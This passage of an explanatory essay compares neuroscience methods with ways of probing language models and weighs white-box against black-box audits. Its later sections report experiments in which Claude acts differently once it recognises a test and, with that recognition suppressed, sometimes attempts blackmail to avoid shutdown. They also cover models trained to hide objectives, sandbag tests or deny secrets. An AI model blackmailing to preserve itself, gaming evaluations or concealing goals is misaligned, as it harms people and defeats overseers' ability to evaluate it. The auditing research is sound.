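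A simple adder shows how this happens. In binary, 1 + 2 is 01 + 10, which gives 11 without carrying a digit. But 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, which needs a carry to give 10. If the carry circuit breaks, a program that adds 1 and 2 still gets 3, while one that adds 1 and 1 gets 0. The carry circuit is necessary for only one of these programs, but its function isn't specific to that program.

The wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to reproduce the chip's operation, so the data contained the design in some form, but the methods couldn't extract it. Jonas and Kording recognised even the clock and memory signals only by comparing their six components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

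In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording suggest that controlling exactly which instructions the chip was running would have let them isolate one operation and see which transistors it needed. A theory that predicted adders would have given them something to look for. They also wanted methods that could search for a hierarchy of parts or combine data from several processors.

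### Replies to the study

Some readers took the result as a judgment of neuroscience's tools. *Testing our tools* (2016), a linguistics blog post about an early version of the paper, answered "Nope!" to the question of whether the tools could deliver an undergraduate's understanding of the chip. Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* (2016) quotes an essay whose author began to question what cognitive neuroscience is trying to achieve.

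The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), among others, asked whether a chip is much like a brain. Jonas and Kording list many differences themselves. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains can sometimes compensate for damage. Jonas and Kording also concede that brain areas may be more specialised than parts of the chip, which would make it more reasonable to study what individual neurons respond to.

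They argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. That is persuasive for noise and size but less so for specialisation. A method that relies on specialised areas could fail on the chip and still work on a brain, so the study doesn't show that neuroscience's findings are wrong. But it shows that these methods can produce familiar-looking results from a system they fail to explain, which makes such results alone weak evidence of understanding.

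The experiment also put the methods at a disadvantage, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, whereas neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one function. Colour matching does this unusually well, since the observer only has to say whether two lights look the same. Jonas and Kording agree that isolating a function would have helped, but they doubt that researchers can usually do so in a brain.

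Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, wrote that an engineer who has traced a radio's components and drawn its circuit diagram has understood how it works. Jonas and Kording's study complicates this view. They had the equivalent diagram for the chip and could use it to reproduce the chip's behaviour, but their analyses didn't reveal how the chip was organised.

### When behaviour determines a mechanism

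Behaviour determines a quantity inside a system when a known constraint on the system's structure ties the two together. Let $M$ be the set of designs that the constraint allows, and let $f_\theta$ be the behaviour of design $\theta$ on every possible input. A quantity $q$ is identifiable if

$$f_\theta = f_{\theta'} \quad \text{implies} \quad q(\theta) = q(\theta')$$

for any two designs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ in $M$. In words, no two allowed designs behave identically but differ in $q$.

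Researchers can identify very little about a system's internals from its behaviour without some constraint on the possible designs. The 6502 adds 8-bit numbers with a circuit of logic gates, but a table of all 65,536 possible sums would give the same answers, so no number of additions could distinguish the two. Response times might, but only if the researcher knew how long each design should take.

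A language model's width is identifiable if $M$ contains only models that end in a single output matrix whose rank equals the width. If $M$ also includes models whose providers add false dimensions, the outputs give only an upper limit on the width. The rotation of $W$ isn't identifiable even when $M$ is limited to the first set.

Estimating depth requires a stronger assumption about the attention layers, and some commercial models don't appear to satisfy it. Estimates of parameter count from factual recall rely only on a trend among open models, without a comparable constraint, and a closed model might not follow that trend.

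### Differences between a model and a brain

An API user can ask far more questions than someone who studies a person. Stockman and Sharpe's 29 men together made at most about 27,000 flicker adjustments, while Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 40 million queries for one model. People get tired and their eyes adapt, but an API can process each request independently of the last. The user can also repeat the same prompt to average out fluctuations.

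People also differ genetically, which makes their measurements harder to combine. Stockman and Sharpe had to allow for two common variants of the L-cone gene, which produce pigments with peak sensitivities about 2.7 nm apart. In their combined genetic data, 56% of the men had one variant and 44% had the other. Measurements from different copies of a language model are easier to combine, because copies of one version normally have the same weights.

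Outsiders know much more about the likely design of a language model than about the organisation of a brain. Most current models are transformers with a linear final layer, and researchers can test their methods on open models whose designs are public. Jonas and Kording want this kind of check for neuroscience, but no brain has a published design.

Neuroscientists, on the other hand, can record from cells, as in the macaque experiments, and even stimulate them one at a time. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, aimed light at individual cones in people's eyes and asked what colour they saw. The cone's type predicted the answer, though reports varied considerably between cones of the same type. An API user can't do either inside a model, so their estimate of a secret width remains unconfirmed unless the provider chooses to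 check it.

A researcher with a model's weights could record and alter every part of the model, as Jonas and Kording could with the chip. But they noted in 2017 that complex artificial neural networks were still opaque even to people with that access.

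## What direct access adds

Someone who has a model's weights can read its width from the number of columns in the output matrix $W$ instead of inferring it. They can also count the parameters, look at the intermediate values the model computes, and change those values to see what happens. The table compares access to outputs with access to weights for eight tasks.

| Task | What outputs give | What weights give | Evidence that compares them |
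|---|---|---|---|
| Width | The rank of the outputs, which normally equals the width | The exact width | Close agreement on open models, and OpenAI's confirmation of five widths |
| Final layer | $W$ times an unknown matrix | $W$ itself | Carlini and colleagues compared recovered and real matrices for eight models |
| Parameter count | Rough estimates from recall, speed and price | The exact count | Tests on open models, with no published confirmation for a closed one |
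| Identity | Whether an endpoint's answers match a reference | An exact reference, but no proof of what the endpoint runs | Trials with known substitutes |
| Change over time | That something changed, but rarely what | Which weights changed, for someone who has both versions | Tests on altered copies of open models |
| Internal representations | The final hidden state, up to a rotation | The numbers at every layer | None, because APIs return nothing from earlier layers |
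| Causes of a behaviour | How answers change with the prompt | How answers change with the model's internal state | Few direct comparisons |
| Hidden objectives | Answers that give the objective away | The same answers, plus internal traces | Several experiments, with mixed results |

An investigator who has the weights can run the model, and so can also use nearly every method that relies on outputs. Direct access adds most when the investigator wants to know what happens between the prompt and the answer.

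### Reading a representation

A transformer keeps a list of $d$ numbers at each position, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. Patterns in these lists can represent things such as an animal or a language. The logit lens is a simple way to look for these patterns. It multiplies the list from an intermediate layer by $W$, as if that layer were the last. This works well in the last few layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model may represent the same thing by a different pattern.

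Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with a method called the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change to the list at layer $\ell$ affects the final list at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a $d \times d$ matrix $J_\ell$. If $x_\ell$ is the list at that layer, the lens gives each token the score

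$$s = W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell),$$

where norm is the model's usual normalisation step. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that the list makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Suppose the running list in the four-token model from the earlier sections is (−1, 2) at some layer, and later layers on average swap its two entries. Without normalisation, the logit lens multiplies (−1, 2) by $W$ and gets scores of −1, 2, 1 and −3, so the second token ranks first. The Jacobian lens applies the average swap first, so it multiplies (2, −1) by $W$ and gets 2, −1, 1 and 3, which ranks the fourth token first.

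Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to several of Anthropic's Claude models. One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". At intermediate layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Changing it to test what it does

A word can appear in the readout without influencing the answer, so the team also changed the running lists. Each token's row of $WJ_\ell$ gives its direction in the space of these lists. The team swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, left the remainder alone, and let the model continue. For example, a list with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant" would end up with 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 units of "ant" (these numbers are invented). The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

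They repeated this with 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so the team also tried swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model computes the number from the animal.

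Another experiment shows why reading a model's internal representations isn't enough. The team gave the model passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then named the language, or a famous author who wrote in it, as if the passage were in French, but it kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, but the model used that representation only to answer the questions.

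An API would have returned only the answers. A model that had memorised a direct link between spinning webs and eight legs would also have answered "8". If the user asked which animal spins webs, a correct reply would show that the model can name the spider, but not whether it had done so to reach "8". Asking the model to explain its answer is no more reliable. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite evidence that language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions.

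Knowing $W$ up to a rotation doesn't help, though the rotation isn't the obstacle. If $R$ is the unknown rotation and the user had all three parts of the formula in the same rotated coordinates, it would cancel:

$$(WR^\top)(RJ_\ell R^\top)(Rx_\ell) = WJ_\ell x_\ell.$$

The user has the first part but not $x_\ell$ or $J_\ell$, because the API never returns $x_\ell$, and $J_\ell$ depends on all the layers above $\ell$. The user can convert logits into the final hidden state, but applying the lens there adds little, because in the last few layers it mostly shows the next token, which the API already returns.

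The lens gives an incomplete picture. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the small set of directions active at any moment accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the running lists. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts. The comparison with a "global workspace", a neuroscientific theory in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once, is also less well supported than the individual swaps. In the most direct test, the team used the same swap, such as France for China, on questions about a country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers.

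Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but they can use the lens on open models. *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example this way.

### Behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test

The same kind of intervention can expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

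The team then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the running lists. The model now called the situation a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). A tester with only the original answers would have seen no attempts in 180 runs and, taking them at face value, would have put the true rate below about 2%.

Removing directions could affect the model's behaviour in other ways, so the 7% isn't an estimate of what the unaltered model would do in a real company. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. But the experiment shows that recognising the test was one reason for the clean result. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that, in general, an absence of failures is weak evidence once a model can tell a test from real use, and recommends examining internal representations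 as well. In this case, an outsider who could read the model's reasoning would at least have had a warning, but some APIs hide that reasoning.

Direct intervention can also find causes that a particular set of prompts misses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal representations often revealed substantial bias where input–output tests showed little. Varying the prompts differently then exposed bias that the first output test had missed, so the problem was real, but a better output test could also have found it.

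### Experiments that vary the auditor's access

Researchers can measure what access adds by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking auditors to find it, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had learned that the programs used to score its answers during training had biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. Four teams with black-box or white-box access tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

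A game with four teams can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. A later game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), used models that deliberately did badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough to identify these models.

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to re-examine the model from the 2025 game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't show them either. But the team already knew the objective and chose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out of a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

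To make such audits repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, then had ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

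With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools were all black-box:

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Asks the model to continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Asks the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue | 51.6% |

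These tools worked this well only when a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results to the agent. Without the second model, the agent did no better using the same techniques than it did with chat alone.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models trained more strongly against confession, the average white-box tool lowered it by almost 4 points. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activations into patterns that people can label. With it, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 with chat alone. The agent found the same bias in 15 runs with assisted text completion and in 15 with assisted prefilling.

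This is good evidence that output methods can be the better way to find a planted behaviour, but the tools differed in more than access. Three of the five white-box tools read the model's internals only on 50 generic prompts, so the agent couldn't choose when to inspect them. Only the black-box tools had a second model to generate varied inputs. Also, on the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

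Black-box tools also did better in an earlier study. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret and deny having it. One model, for example, tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. In all three settings, the most effective methods relied on prefilling. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped a small language model guess the secrets, but not as much.

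However, the "black-box" access in these experiments is broader than what most customers get. Cywiński and colleagues include techniques that ordinary APIs may not allow, such as asking the model to complete an unfinished user message. Anyone with the weights can use all of these techniques. The success of black-box tools is therefore partly an argument for giving auditors more access than a normal customer account provides, even if they never examine the model's internals.

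Output methods can also fail badly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors working from a model's outputs missed a secret loyalty that appeared only under narrow conditions, and detection rose only modestly after they learned whom it benefited.

For very small models, having the weights can add little to what someone can learn from queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to write simple formulas that reproduced the predictions of models trained on data from stroke patients. For two neural networks, the formulas explained 94.7% of the variation in the predictions when Astra could only send queries and 95.1% when it also had the weights. With queries alone, it found a planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

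The result is unlikely to hold for language models. These networks had 25 inputs and at most two hidden layers of 8 to 32 units each, so Astra could test them thoroughly. The comparison with weights also didn't include the planted flaws, so it doesn't show whether weights help find flaws.

### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that outside audits need white-box access for much more than interpretability tools. A model accepts too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all, so testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A hidden trigger phrase, for example, might never be tested. An API also combines the model with any filters around it, so an auditor can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request.

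An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of finding them by trial and error. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether this brings out a harmful ability that doesn't normally show in its outputs.

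They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Through an API, the auditor could only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With direct access, they could train a classifier to detect a user's stated politics from the model's internal representations. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. But a model that understands the conversation will probably represent the user's politics somewhere, so this test may seldom provide that evidence.

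*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Output tests work on any model design, carry less risk than stronger forms of access, and measure how the system behaves in practice. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 strengthen this defence by showing that reading a model's internals doesn't automatically help an auditor find what is wrong.

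The two positions are compatible, since a minimum level of access can be necessary without being enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more. The experiments weaken the part of the case for white-box access that rests on current interpretability tools. They have little bearing on the rest of Casper and colleagues' argument, because the auditors were looking for behaviours that they knew or suspected were there. None of the experiments tested whether an auditor could rule out a hidden behaviour, which is much harder and matters more for a model that passes its tests. Casper and colleagues admit that thoroughly analysing a large model's internals is still an open challenge, so access to the weights doesn't yet let auditors rule out hidden behaviours either.

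Developers have reason to worry that white-box audits would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. The developer would have to choose carefully what to return, because an auditor who received both the hidden state $h$ and the logits $z = Wh$ for $d$ independent prompts could solve for $W$ exactly, including the rotation. A developer could instead let auditors work at its offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

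### Weights don't show what the endpoint runs

Even complete access to a set of weights doesn't prove that the public endpoint uses them. A company could show an auditor one model and serve customers another, or replace the model after the audit.

From outside, an auditor can check this only by testing the endpoint's outputs, and having the weights makes those tests easier. The auditor can generate as many reference answers as they need, at settings they control, even for a closed model. If the endpoint returns logprobs, they can compare these with their own, allowing for small differences between hardware. If it returns enough logprobs, they can also check the outputs against the model's image and ellipsoid. Without the weights, that check would take a great deal of money and computing for a closed model.

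For an endpoint such as GPT-6 Astra, which returns no logprobs, the auditor would have to compare text samples. They would need to repeat the test regularly and send it from ordinary customer accounts so that the provider couldn't easily recognise it.
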